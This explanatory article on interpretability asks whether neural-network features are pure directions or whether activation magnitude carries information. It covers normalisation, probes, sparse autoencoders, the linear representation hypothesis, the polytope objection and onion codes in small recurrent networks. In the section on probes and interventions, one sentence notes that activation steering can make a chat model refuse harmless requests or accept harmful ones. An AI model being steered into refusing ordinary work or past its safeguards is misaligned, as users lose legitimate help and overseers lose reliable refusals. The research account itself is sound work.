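# Information carried by activation magnitude, and whether features can be directions alone

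## Vectors, directions, lengths and normalisation

A neural network computes by passing lists of numbers from one layer to the next. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside such networks, want to know how those numbers encode properties such as a text being in French, a review being favourable, or a word being third in a sequence. The most common working answer treats each such property, or feature, as a direction in the space of possible lists. A French text shifts the numbers in a particular direction, and the distance they shift indicates only how strongly the feature is present. Some findings are hard to reconcile with this view because the size of the numbers seems to carry information of its own. Whether directions can account for those findings depends first on what "size" means, since the word can refer to several different quantities.

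### Activation vectors and the residual stream

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input, or for one token (a word or a piece of a word). A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Many papers call an activation vector a hidden state, especially in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a single vector forward from step to step.

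Transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep a separate vector for every token, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector at layer ℓ as a running sum:

h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything the attention and MLP blocks have added up to layer ℓ)

Here h₀ is the token's initial embedding. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks transform each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. A later block can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite, so a vector deep in the network is a sum of contributions that can differ greatly in size.

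The norm of such a vector, written ‖h‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the vector by its norm gives its direction, a vector of length one. A coefficient is the amount of one feature's direction in the vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, splits an activation into a part along a feature's unit direction and a part perpendicular to it, and uses the signed length of the first part as the feature's strength. This signed length is the dot product of the activation and the unit direction, computed by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results.

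### Four things called magnitude

If d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular directions of length one and h = 3·d₁ + 1·d₂, then the coefficients of h are 3 and 1. By Pythagoras, its norm is √(3² + 1²) = √10, about 3.16. Doubling h gives 6·d₁ + 2·d₂, which doubles both coefficients and the norm, but the direction of h and the 3:1 ratio between its coefficients don't change.

A paper that reports that magnitude matters may mean the coefficient of one feature, such as the 3 in front of d₁. This sense is closest to the everyday idea of intensity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the position along a feature's direction as tracking how much of a property the input has, for properties that come in degrees, such as weight, loudness or redness.

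Magnitude may instead mean the norm of the whole vector. The norm combines all the features, so it does not show which of them is large. For example, 3·d₁ + 1·d₂ and 1·d₁ + 3·d₂ both have norm √10.

A single entry of the vector h is generally not the coefficient of any feature direction. For example, if d₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), then h = 3d₁ + d₂ = (1.8, 2.6), and neither entry equals 3 or 1. Individual entries matter where the network treats the axes separately. In the hidden layer of an MLP block, a nonlinear function acts on each entry alone, so Barez and colleagues count the axes there as meaningful. In the residual stream, they expect features to lie along arbitrary directions. On the standard picture, a huge value in one residual-stream entry is therefore surprising in a way that a huge coefficient is not.

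The last quantity is the relative scale of parts that the network has summed, which is 3:1 here. The parts can point in the same direction. For example, the number 47 combines 4 tens and 7 units, and anyone who knows the scales can recover both digits. A network could in principle do the same with activations, storing two items in a single coefficient along one direction.

These quantities depend on one another. Raising only the coefficient of d₁ from 3 to 6 lengthens h and also turns it towards d₁, reducing the angle between them from about 18 degrees to about 9. The direction of h therefore depends on the strength of each feature relative to the others. It stays the same only when all the coefficients are multiplied by the same positive factor.

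### What normalisation layers discard

That distinction matters in transformers because of a step that rescales vectors. In most current language models a normalisation layer stands in front of each attention and MLP block, and the block receives the rescaled copy. Two versions are common. For a vector x with n entries, mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance of the entries from their mean), LayerNorm computes

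LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + bᵢ

where g and b are lists of learned numbers, the gain and the bias, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute, leaves out the mean and the bias:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n + ε)

If we ignore ε, multiplying x by any positive number c doesn't change the output of RMSNorm or LayerNorm, so both give the same output for h and 2h. In RMSNorm, the numerator and the root are both multiplied by c, which cancels. In LayerNorm, the mean μ is also multiplied by c, so every difference xᵢ − μ is too, as is σ, and c cancels again. The table works through the example for RMSNorm with all gains set to one.

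| Quantity | h | 2h | After RMSNorm, from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of d₁ and d₂ | 3 and 1 | 6 and 2 | 1.34 and 0.45 |
| Norm | 3.16 | 6.32 | 1.41 |
| Largest entry | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.16 |
| Ratio of the two parts | 3:1 | 3:1 | 3:1 |

Before RMSNorm applies its gain, its outputs all lie on a sphere of radius √n. The gain stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that, for both normalisation layers, the outputs always lie on a fixed ellipsoid. An output's length can therefore vary with its direction, but it doesn't depend on the input's length.

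The constant ε makes this slightly untrue. A typical implementation, like the one in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026), sets ε to one millionth, which shortens the output for the vector h above by about one part in ten million. The input's length would noticeably affect the output's length only for vectors whose entries are around a thousandth, for which the output shrinks to about 70 per cent of its full length.

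LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so adding 5 to every entry of the input does not change the output. *Dead Directions* (2026) shows that LayerNorm's output therefore never varies along one direction, and that RMSNorm has no such universal direction. The difference seems small in practice. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) compared language models of both types and found that their hidden vectors have, on average, no component along (1, 1, …, 1) anyway. Zhang and Sennrich had already found that RMSNorm performs about as well as LayerNorm while cutting running time by 7 to 64 per cent, depending on the model.

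Braun lists normalisation among the possible reasons why networks would encode features as directions, since rescaling a vector preserves its direction. Length still matters in a transformer, however, because the normalisation layer rescales only the copy that enters a block, while the block's output is added to the unscaled residual stream. The same update turns a longer vector less. For example, a perpendicular update of length 1 turns h by about 18 degrees but turns 2h by only about 9. A vector's length therefore affects later directions even though no block receives that length as an input.

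The divisor also couples otherwise unrelated features. If we add a third perpendicular part of size 10 to h, the coefficient of d₁ after RMSNorm in three dimensions falls from 1.64 to 0.50, although the d₁ part of h is unchanged. Barez and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant for any one input, which is convenient for splitting a computation into additive parts. This is less safe when studying what happens as one of those parts grows.

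### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

Most evidence about features comes from three kinds of tool. A linear probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from activation vectors. For a yes-or-no property, it computes a weighted sum of the entries, w·h + b, and outputs yes when the result passes a threshold. If the probe succeeds, the property is linearly decodable, but success can depend on how the property is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent. A probe's output depends on the size of h, since doubling h doubles w·h. However, a single threshold cannot separate medium values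 along a line from both smaller and larger ones, so a yes-or-no probe would miss a property that the network marks by a medium coefficient.

The weights of a good probe need not point along the feature's direction. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the vector that a feature adds to the activation from the vector that recovers its coefficient. Suppose two features have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are not perpendicular. If their coefficients are 3 and 1, the activation is (3.6, 0.8). Its dot product with (1, 0) is 3.6, which is 0.6 too high because the second feature interferes. The probe vector (1, −0.75) cancels the interference and gives exactly 3. Many researchers suspect that networks store more features than they have dimensions (the superposition hypothesis). If so, the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular,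 so interference is hard to avoid and a dot product with a feature's direction only estimates its coefficient.

Decodable information may also sit in a vector without the network using it. Researchers test for use with an intervention, in which they change an activation, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the output. They may copy in the activation from another input (activation patching), remove the part along some direction, or add a multiple of a chosen vector v, so that h becomes h + αv. This last method, steering, can make a chat model refuse harmless requests or accept harmful ones. A change in behaviour is evidence that the altered part has a causal role, though Barez and colleagues warn that the intervention may work through pathways the network does not normally use. Steering also usually changes both the norm and the direction of h. For example, adding 2·d₁ to h =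 3·d₁ + 1·d₂ gives 5·d₁ + 1·d₂, which differs from h in both. Testing the effect of length alone requires rescaling the whole vector.

Probes and steering vectors usually require the researcher to name a feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for features without being told what they are. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero. The decoder holds a dictionary with one direction for each entry of z, multiplies each direction by its entry, and adds up the results to give a reconstruction ĥ. In the standard version described by Barez and colleagues, training minimises

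‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values of z)

averaged over many activations. The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the other term is a sparsity penalty, whose weight λ sets how strongly training favours explanations with few active features. Left alone, an SAE could cheat by making every entry of z small and every dictionary direction long, so designers usually fix the directions at length one. All information about size then has to sit in z, whose entries serve as estimates of the coefficients. The penalty pushes those estimates too low, an effect known as shrinkage.

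The best-known SAE feature is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues describe how increasing its coefficient steered the model's text towards the bridge.

### The weak and the strong hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis underlies these tools. In its popular form, given by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), it says that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. They added that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which the Othello probes later supported. Smith pointed out in 2024 that the hypothesis has a weak reading, that some features are directions, and a strong reading, that all of them are.

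A single feature that the network uses and that is not a direction would refute the strong form as Smith put it, but Braun's wording, "all or the vast majority", allows for exceptions. Lee and colleagues list several candidate counterexamples, including circular arrangements of the days of the week in transformers and, more relevant to magnitude, nested shells of different sizes that encode token position in small recurrent networks. The weak form has ample supporting evidence, but almost nothing could count against it, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the "some" features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the claim for one feature at a time, name the model, layer and dataset, and say whether they mean that the feature is decodable or that the network uses it.

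"Linear" has no settled meaning. Some researchers mean only that each feature has a one-dimensional direction. Others, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes, also require that features add together and that scaling a feature scales its representation. Only the stricter definition implies anything definite about magnitude.

The dispute matters in practice because the tools assume an answer. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025. In the work they classified, the most common use by far was to justify linear probes, SAEs or steering rather than to test the claim. SAEs rely on the hypothesis in two ways. According to Garg and colleagues, they assume that activations are sums of feature vectors and that a linear step can recover the features' values. The second assumption is much more demanding. With k features active at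 once, linear recovery needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly with the square of k, while a suitable nonlinear method needs a number that grows in proportion to k. If a network stored two different items along one direction at two different sizes, an SAE dictionary could describe both with the same direction, and a researcher who labelled that direction from its strongest examples would identify only one of the items.

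## What the linear account of features says about magnitude

The linear account implies that no network stores two different items along one direction at two different magnitudes. Its proponents hold that magnitude represents the intensity of a feature, so a finding that magnitude matters may simply confirm what they expect. Whether a finding counts against the account depends on their definitions.

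### A sum of coefficients times directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ and the network represents several active features by the sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here xᵢ is the coefficient of feature i. On the linear account, doubling the activation 3·d₁ + 1·d₂ doubles the strength of both features. A direction-only account would lose this difference, because the original and doubled activations have the same direction.

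Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect graded coefficients. A neuron takes the dot product of its weights and its input, so its weights act as a template, and the neuron fires more strongly the better the input matches. A network that detects features this way gets coefficients that grow with the quality of the match, without a separate mechanism for encoding strength.

Their definition also limits the role of magnitude, because they want the meaning of each feature to be independent of the values of the other features, a property they call decomposability. This excludes a code in which a reader must know the size of one part before interpreting another. Linearity in their sense describes only how features map to activations. The features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. A network could therefore compute "very loud" from "loud" with a threshold and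 give the result its own direction, and the representation would still be linear.

### Addition, scaling and rays

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later found this definition confusing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he argued that it mixed the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept the second claim and expressed it as two properties. The first, "Composition as Addition", is that a network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. The second, "Intensity as Scaling", is that multiplying a feature's vector by a positive number changes how intensely the feature is present but not its meaning.

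This version allows features that need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which some transformers arrange in a circle. Suppose the seven days sit at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78). Doubling Tuesday's vector gives about (1.25, 1.56), and halving it gives about (0.31, 0.39). Both points lie on the half-line from the origin through Tuesday, which Olah calls a ray. Every point on the ray represents Tuesday at a different intensity, and as the intensity falls to zero, the whole circle contracts to the origin.

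Every nonzero activation is a length multiplied by a unit direction. If all points with the same unit direction share a meaning, two points with different meanings must have different unit directions. Under this account, the days of the week therefore cannot lie along one ray, with Monday at distance 1, Tuesday at distance 2 and Wednesday at distance 3.

Olah notes that a bias (a constant vector that the network adds to every activation) can shift the point where the rays start. If they start at (0, 1), then (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on different rays, even though both lie on one line through the origin. An experimenter who doubles a whole activation vector also doubles the bias, so the result may lie on a ray with a different meaning, which would not violate Intensity as Scaling.

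Olah thought these two properties mattered much more than whether features are one-dimensional. If some features are multidimensional, most interpretability work needs little change, because each ray still behaves like an ordinary feature that a probe can find. But if features do not add and scale, basic questions become open again, including how to interpret a network's weights.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) adopt the same scheme and state it without exceptions: "All features have a magnitude dimension." They studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires it to track the number of characters since the last break. A linear probe recovered this count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that the probe accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form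 a twisting curve rather than a single line, even though a count seems well suited to being stored as a magnitude. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation in these activations. A higher count moves the activation along the curve and so changes its angle.

To check that the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Making this swap in only the six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. Length can then represent something other than the count, and they interpret the length of the activation's projection onto those six dimensions as the model's confidence in its count. The swap supports their claim about position on the curve, but it does not test this interpretation of length.

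### Can later layers read the intensity?

Addition and scaling do not guarantee that a later layer can recover a feature's intensity. Olah therefore considered a third condition, that a feature be "almost linearly readable", meaning that some linear function recovers its intensity with only a little noise. This follows from addition and scaling for well-separated one-dimensional features, but it may not for a circle or a curve, where neighbouring points are nearly parallel by design. Olah was unsure how to formalise the condition and whether it belongs in the definition.

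Garg and colleagues have since supplied a formal version. A feature with value zᵢ is linearly accessible if there is a probe vector bᵢ for which

|bᵢ·h − zᵢ| < ε

on every input under consideration, where ε is the error allowed. They also show that the lengths of the vectors limit how features can be arranged. Suppose c₁, c₂ and s are perpendicular vectors of length one, and two features have the vectors c₁ + 10s and c₂ + 10s. These point in almost the same direction, about 8 degrees apart, because both consist mostly of the shared part 10s. A probe along c₁ still recovers the first coefficient exactly, since c₁ is perpendicular to everything in the second vector.

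Garg and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that many features can have nearly parallel vectors and remain readable. The construction works because the vectors are long. If feature vectors and their probes are limited to length one, the directions of different features must become perpendicular as the allowed error shrinks to zero. Two nearly parallel activations can therefore differ in content while the representation stays linear, if they share a large component and differ by a small one.

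The guarantee of readability also requires the coefficients to be bounded. Garg and colleagues prove it for coefficients between −1 and 1, though any other bounded interval would work. Outside the interval, the error grows in proportion to the coefficients. If the probe for one feature has a dot product of 0.01 with another feature's vector, a coefficient of 1 on the other feature shifts the reading by 0.01, while a coefficient of 1,000 shifts it by 10. One extremely strong feature could therefore hide the intensities of many weaker ones.

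### Concepts with a length of their own

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, started with directions without magnitude and found that they needed to add magnitude. They represent a concept at the last layer of a language model by a vector that has a particular effect on the output. Adding any positive multiple of the vector to the activation must make the concept more probable and leave the probabilities of unrelated concepts unchanged. If a vector v meets this definition, so do 2v and 100v, so the definition fixes a direction with "no notion of magnitude". Researchers need magnitudes to combine concepts, because the sum of an "animal" vector and a "mammal" vector depends on how long each one is.

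Their solution depends on how the model scores words: it takes the dot product of its activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities. Adding α times the unit direction u for "animal" raises a word's score by α times the dot product of u and that word's vector. If u represents "animal" and nothing more specific, adding it must raise the scores of all animal words, such as "dog" and "parrot", by the same amount. Park and colleagues prove that, with a suitable choice of coordinates and origin, the dot product of u and a word's vector is a positive constant b for every animal word and zero for every other word. They use b to set the length of the concept's vector.

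The length of a concept's vector affects the geometry. Park and colleagues' theory predicts, for example, that the "animal" vector is perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors. If "animal" is (3, 0) and "mammal" is (3, 4), the difference is (0, 4), which is perpendicular to "animal". Shortening both vectors to length one turns "mammal" into (0.6, 0.8) and the difference into (−0.4, 0.8), which is no longer perpendicular to "animal". Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in Google's Gemma model and found that their arrangement matched the hierarchy of meanings. The theory covers only the final layer.

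For a given concept, the length b is the same for every text, but the multiple α can vary. By the theorem, adding αu multiplies the odds that the next word is an animal word by e^(αb), whatever the odds were before, so the odds double whenever αb rises by about 0.69. In this setting, intensity measures how strongly the model favours animal words, not the number of animals or the degree to which something is an animal.

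### Degree, evidence and salience

Interpreting the coefficient as intensity, in the everyday sense of degree, suits features such as loudness, but not entities such as the Golden Gate Bridge or properties that something either has or lacks. For these, Beckmann and Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take the coefficient to reflect how much evidence the input gives for the feature, or how salient the input makes it. This fits the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds most strongly to the bridge but might respond weakly to similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks.

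The degree of a property and the strength of the evidence for it can vary independently. "It may have been deafening" gives weak evidence of great loudness, while "it was certainly audible" gives strong evidence of slight loudness. A single coefficient cannot represent both. To keep them separate, a network must use another direction for one of them or use a nonlinear code.

The range of meanings could also make Intensity as Scaling impossible to refute, because a defender could call almost anything that varies with size "intensity". The claim stays testable as long as it requires an order. Braun requires a feature's strength to vary monotonically with its coefficient, never reversing as the coefficient grows. The effect may level off beyond some maximum, and Braun allows that magnitude might mean something different for categories without a natural order, such as languages. Placing the days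 of the week along one ray fails this requirement, because a later day is not a stronger degree of an earlier one.

Object size, one of Braun's examples of an ordered feature, is less clear-cut. Moving along a size direction might take a representation from mouse-sized to elephant-sized, which would change which animal fits best. If the direction represents size, this is a change of degree, but a researcher who had labelled the two ends "mouse" and "elephant" would describe it as a change of content. Whether a finding violates the scaling property can therefore depend on the choice of features, as linearity in general does.

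### The polytope objection

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that in networks with thresholds, scaling an activation can change more than the intensity of its features. In a network made only of linear steps, multiplying one layer's activation by 4 multiplies every later activation by 4 and leaves their directions unchanged. But many networks pass each neuron's value through ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Scaling can then push a neuron across its threshold, which changes the direction of a later layer's activation.

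Suppose a layer's activation is (h₁, h₂), and the next layer has two neurons that compute ReLU(h₁) and ReLU(h₂ − 3). The table shows one input direction at three scales.

| Activation | Its angle | Next layer | Its angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 27° | (2, 0) | 0° |
| (8, 4) | 27° | (8, 1) | 7° |
| (60, 30) | 27° | (60, 27) | 24° |

At the smallest scale, the second neuron outputs zero. When the input is four times larger, the neuron is active and the next layer's output points in a different direction. The constant −3 causes this change because it does not grow with the input. With ReLU alone, scaling the input would not change the output's direction, because ReLU(4x) = 4·ReLU(x). As the input grows further, the constant matters less, and the output's angle approaches the input's.

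According to Elhage and colleagues, thresholds make superposition workable by suppressing weak interference between features. Thresholds also make later directions depend on scale, so proponents of the linear account cannot dismiss them as a minor complication.

Black and colleagues demonstrated the effect in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They multiplied an image's activation in a hidden layer by various factors, keeping its direction fixed, and the network's predicted class changed. For example, when they scaled up the activation for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. The classes predicted at different scales were often related in meaning, and Black and colleagues saw this as a reason to amend the features-as-directions view instead of abandoning it.

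One of their other experiments supports treating features as directions. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they grouped the activations of one layer according to which neurons were above their thresholds. They also extracted 64 directions from the same activations with a standard factorisation method. Most of these directions appeared to have a single meaning. If directions changed meaning as they crossed thresholds, each one should have matched groups with unrelated meanings.

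One objection to the scaling experiment is that a network can't be expected to behave sensibly on activations far outside its normal range. Black and colleagues agreed, and argued that this supports their case. If directions keep their meaning only within some range, which they call a "distribution of validity", then a theory of features should specify that range. The features-as-directions view does not, because it assumes that a direction is valid at every scale.

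Black and colleagues proposed that thresholds supply the missing limits. The neurons' thresholds together divide activation space into regions called polytopes. Within each region, the same neurons are on. (Whether such regions should replace directions as the basic unit of explanation is a separate question.) They predicted that a scaled activation would change class where it crossed many boundaries between regions.

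The evidence only partly supported this. As they shrank an activation towards the origin, it crossed a dense band of boundaries, about halfway there in the plotted examples. As they enlarged it, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed often. They concluded that boundaries mark the inner limit of the range but not the outer one.

The controls make even the inner limit harder to interpret. Random-noise directions met the same dense band, so the band may have nothing to do with meaningful features. Untrained networks had no band, which suggests that training creates it. However, the untrained network's predicted class never changed, because different inputs converged on the same output. That network therefore can't be used to test whether boundaries and class changes occur together.

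Scaling up an activation can change the predicted class even if the activation stays within one region. Within a region, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, and the constant does not grow with the activation. Suppose two classes have the scores c and 0.5c + 3, where c is the scale. At c = 4 the second class wins by 5 to 4, and at c = 8 the first wins by 8 to 7, although no neuron has switched on or off. Black and colleagues offer a related explanation, that large activations may move further under the same transformation.

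The objection defeats the claim that a direction has the same effects at every scale, but it is weaker against the linear account. Elhage and colleagues require only the step from features to activations to be linear, so later layers may respond nonlinearly to a feature's intensity. Similarly, a thermometer connected to an alarm that sounds above 60 degrees still measures temperature above that point. Scaling a whole activation vector also scales any bias within it, so it may have changed more than the intensity of the cougar's features. In transformers, normalisation cancels changes in the vector's overall length, so thresholds depend on the strength of one feature relative to the others.

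What thresholds do establish is that a network could give different meanings to different sizes. The combination

ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

equals 1 when x is 2, and equals zero when x is below 1 or above 3. It detects a medium coefficient and ignores small and large ones. The detector uses three neurons, whereas a single neuron can pick out an ordinary linear feature, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that nonlinear codes are generally inefficient for networks. That is a reason to expect few of them, but only evidence from trained networks can show whether any exist.

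### A test for later cases

Evidence about magnitude counts against the linear account only if magnitude changes which content an activation represents, the network uses that difference, and both happen at magnitudes the network itself produces.

To establish that scale changes content and not just amount, a researcher needs to show that the items have no order in which a larger size means more of the same thing, and that they differ in scale after allowing for any bias. A difference in one entry of the vector is not enough. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) presents a method that assigns each concept an interval of a single neuron's values, centred on the neuron's average for that concept, so different intervals of one neuron can belong to different concepts. The linear account can accommodate this if the concepts' full activation vectors differ in direction. For example, if one concept produces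 the activation (2, 5) and another produces (4, −5), the first entry separates them by size, but the whole vectors point in different directions. Two concepts that shared a direction in the full activation and differed only in how far along it they lay would be a problem for the account.

Showing that a network uses magnitude to tell two items apart requires an intervention. The most direct test is to change the relevant magnitude while holding the direction fixed, and see whether the network's behaviour switches from what suits one item to what suits the other. If the network only responded more weakly to the same item, that would be an ordinary effect of intensity.

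Requiring natural scales answers the complaint about unfair experiments. Researchers can record the sizes that arise on ordinary inputs and keep their interventions within that range. The best-known steering demonstration went far beyond it. When Anthropic's researchers held the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, the model stopped describing itself as an AI without a body and said: "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This result reveals little about what the coefficient represents in normal operation, even though the shift from mentioning a bridge to claiming to be one might look like a change of content. The cougar experiment has the same problem wherever the scaled activations leave the usual range. Onion representations are a more promising challenge, because the small networks that use them learn during training to store different items at different scales.

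## Small trained networks that store different items at different scales

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat lists of one to nine symbols. They picked each symbol at random from a set of 30, so a symbol could occur more than once. The network read the list, followed by a marker, and then had to output the symbols in their original order. It received each symbol it produced as its next input, and the smallest networks turned out to depend on this feedback.

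All the networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of recurrent network. Whatever a GRU remembers of the list must sit in its hidden state when the list ends. At step t the state becomes

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector u_t is a candidate for the new state, with entries between −1 and 1, and z_t is the update gate, with entries between 0 and 1. The network computes both from the current input and the previous state. Where the gate is near 1 (open), the candidate replaces the old value. Where it is near 0 (closed), the old value stays. Each entry of the state, with its own gate value, is called a channel.

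Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 channels, on a million lists. On new lists, the 48-channel networks reproduced the whole list 95 per cent of the time, the 64-channel networks 97 per cent, and the larger ones almost always.

### Looking for a place for each position

The linear account suggests that each position in the list has its own subspace (a line, plane or larger flat region through the origin) and that the symbol at that position determines the part of the state in that subspace. Csordás and colleagues tested this hypothesis first.

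Their test spliced two states together. Suppose the target list is b d a c. The network reads a "base" list that matches the target at positions 2 and 4 and has random symbols elsewhere. Separately, it reads a "source" list that matches the target at positions 1 and 3. The experimenter then copies the parts of the source state thought to store positions 1 and 3 into the base state. If those are the right parts, the network will output b d a c even though it has never read that list.

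Csordás and colleagues did not know in advance where the subspaces lay, so they trained a rotation of the state's axes together with a table that assigned each rotated axis to one position or to none. They kept the GRU's weights frozen.

Their second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring symbols (bigrams). With feedback, a network that has just produced d can find the pair that starts with d and output its other half. This is enough for any list without repeated symbols. In a b a c, however, a is followed by b in one place and by c in another, so the network would need something more. Under this hypothesis, replacing one symbol means replacing two pairs, so the experimenters changed only one position at a time.

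The table shows the share of lists that came out as intended. The last column shows results for the onion hypothesis, which Csordás and colleagues formed after the other two hypotheses failed on the smallest networks.

| Channels | Position subspaces | Bigram subspaces | Onion intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
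| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The largest networks keep each position in its own subspace, as the linear account predicts. The networks with 256 channels seem to store pairs. Results at 128 channels are mixed. Csordás and colleagues' introduction lists this size among those with position subspaces, but their score of 0.01 contradicts that. At 48 and 64 channels, neither kind of subspace explains anything, although the networks do the task well.

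Csordás and colleagues tested whether a search might fail only because the method works poorly on small states. They trained more GRUs, which received no feedback while producing their output. In these networks, the same method successfully replaced bigrams 95 per cent of the time with 64 channels, and single positions every time with 128 channels. The method can therefore find subspaces in a 64-channel state when they exist.

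### Gates that close gradually

The explanation came from the gates. In a network with 1,024 channels, the gates of individual channels closed abruptly at different points in the list. A channel whose gate closes after the third symbol keeps what it held then, so different positions end up in different channels. In a network with 64 channels, all the gates closed gradually and together, which suggested that the network wrote each new symbol into the same channels at a smaller scale.

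The update equation shows why. If we ignore the influence of the old state on the candidate, the symbol at position j enters with weight z_j, and every later step multiplies it by 1 − z. Suppose the gate takes the values 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05 over three symbols. The weights in the final state are then

- first symbol: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.61
- second symbol: 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19
- third symbol: 0.05

A gate that stayed at 0.5 would give 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 instead, with the newest symbol largest. The network closes its gates, so the oldest symbol, which it has to output first, stays largest.

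This led to the third hypothesis, that each symbol has one direction, whatever its position, and its scale records the position. Csordás and colleagues called the result an onion representation, because a reader has to remove the outer layer to reach the next one.

### A worked example

Take two symbols, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and let the scales for positions 1, 2 and 3 be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The list a, b, a gives

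1·(1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 1) + 0.01·(1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

Reading the list back starts with the symbol that has the largest entry, which is a. Subtracting a at scale 1 leaves (0.01, 0.1), so b is now largest. Subtracting b at scale 0.1 leaves (0.01, 0), which is the final a. Feedback makes this subtraction possible in the GRU by supplying the symbol just produced, which the network needs to identify what to subtract.

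A linear probe cannot read position 2 from this vector. Over all eight lists of three symbols, the first entry takes these values:

| Symbol at position 2 | First entry of the state |
|---|---|
| a | 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11 |
| b | 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01 |

The second entry doesn't help a linear probe, because the two entries always add up to 1.11, so thresholding a weighted sum of them is equivalent to thresholding the first entry alone. For position 1, the outermost layer of the onion, any threshold between 0.11 and 1 separates the two symbols perfectly. For position 2, the symbol goes from b to a, back to b and then to a again as the first entry increases, so the best threshold gets only six of the eight lists right. For position 3, the symbol changes at every step, and the best threshold gets five right.

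The scales also have to shrink fast enough. Csordás and colleagues built a simplified model in which each scale is 0.4 times the one before, and all five training runs solved the task perfectly. At this ratio, everything stored after a given symbol adds up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, which is less than 0.67 of that symbol's own scale, so the symbol due next always dominates. With a ratio of 0.6, the three copies of b in a, b, b, b would add up to 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216, or about 1.18 times the scale of a, and outweigh it.

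### Editing and reading the trained networks

To find out whether trained GRUs really use such a code, Csordás and colleagues tried to edit one symbol in the stored list. Their onion intervention changes the symbol at position j by computing

s_j = g·γ^j + β·j + b

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old])

Here E[new] and E[old] are vectors for the new and old symbols, which the experimenters trained for this purpose, and s_j is the scale for position j. Each symbol has the same vector at every position. The exponential term γ^j mostly determines the scale, and the other terms let it depart from an exact exponential. In the worked example, changing position 2 from b to a means adding 0.1·(a − b), which turns (1.01, 0.1) into (1.11, 0), the code for a, a, a.

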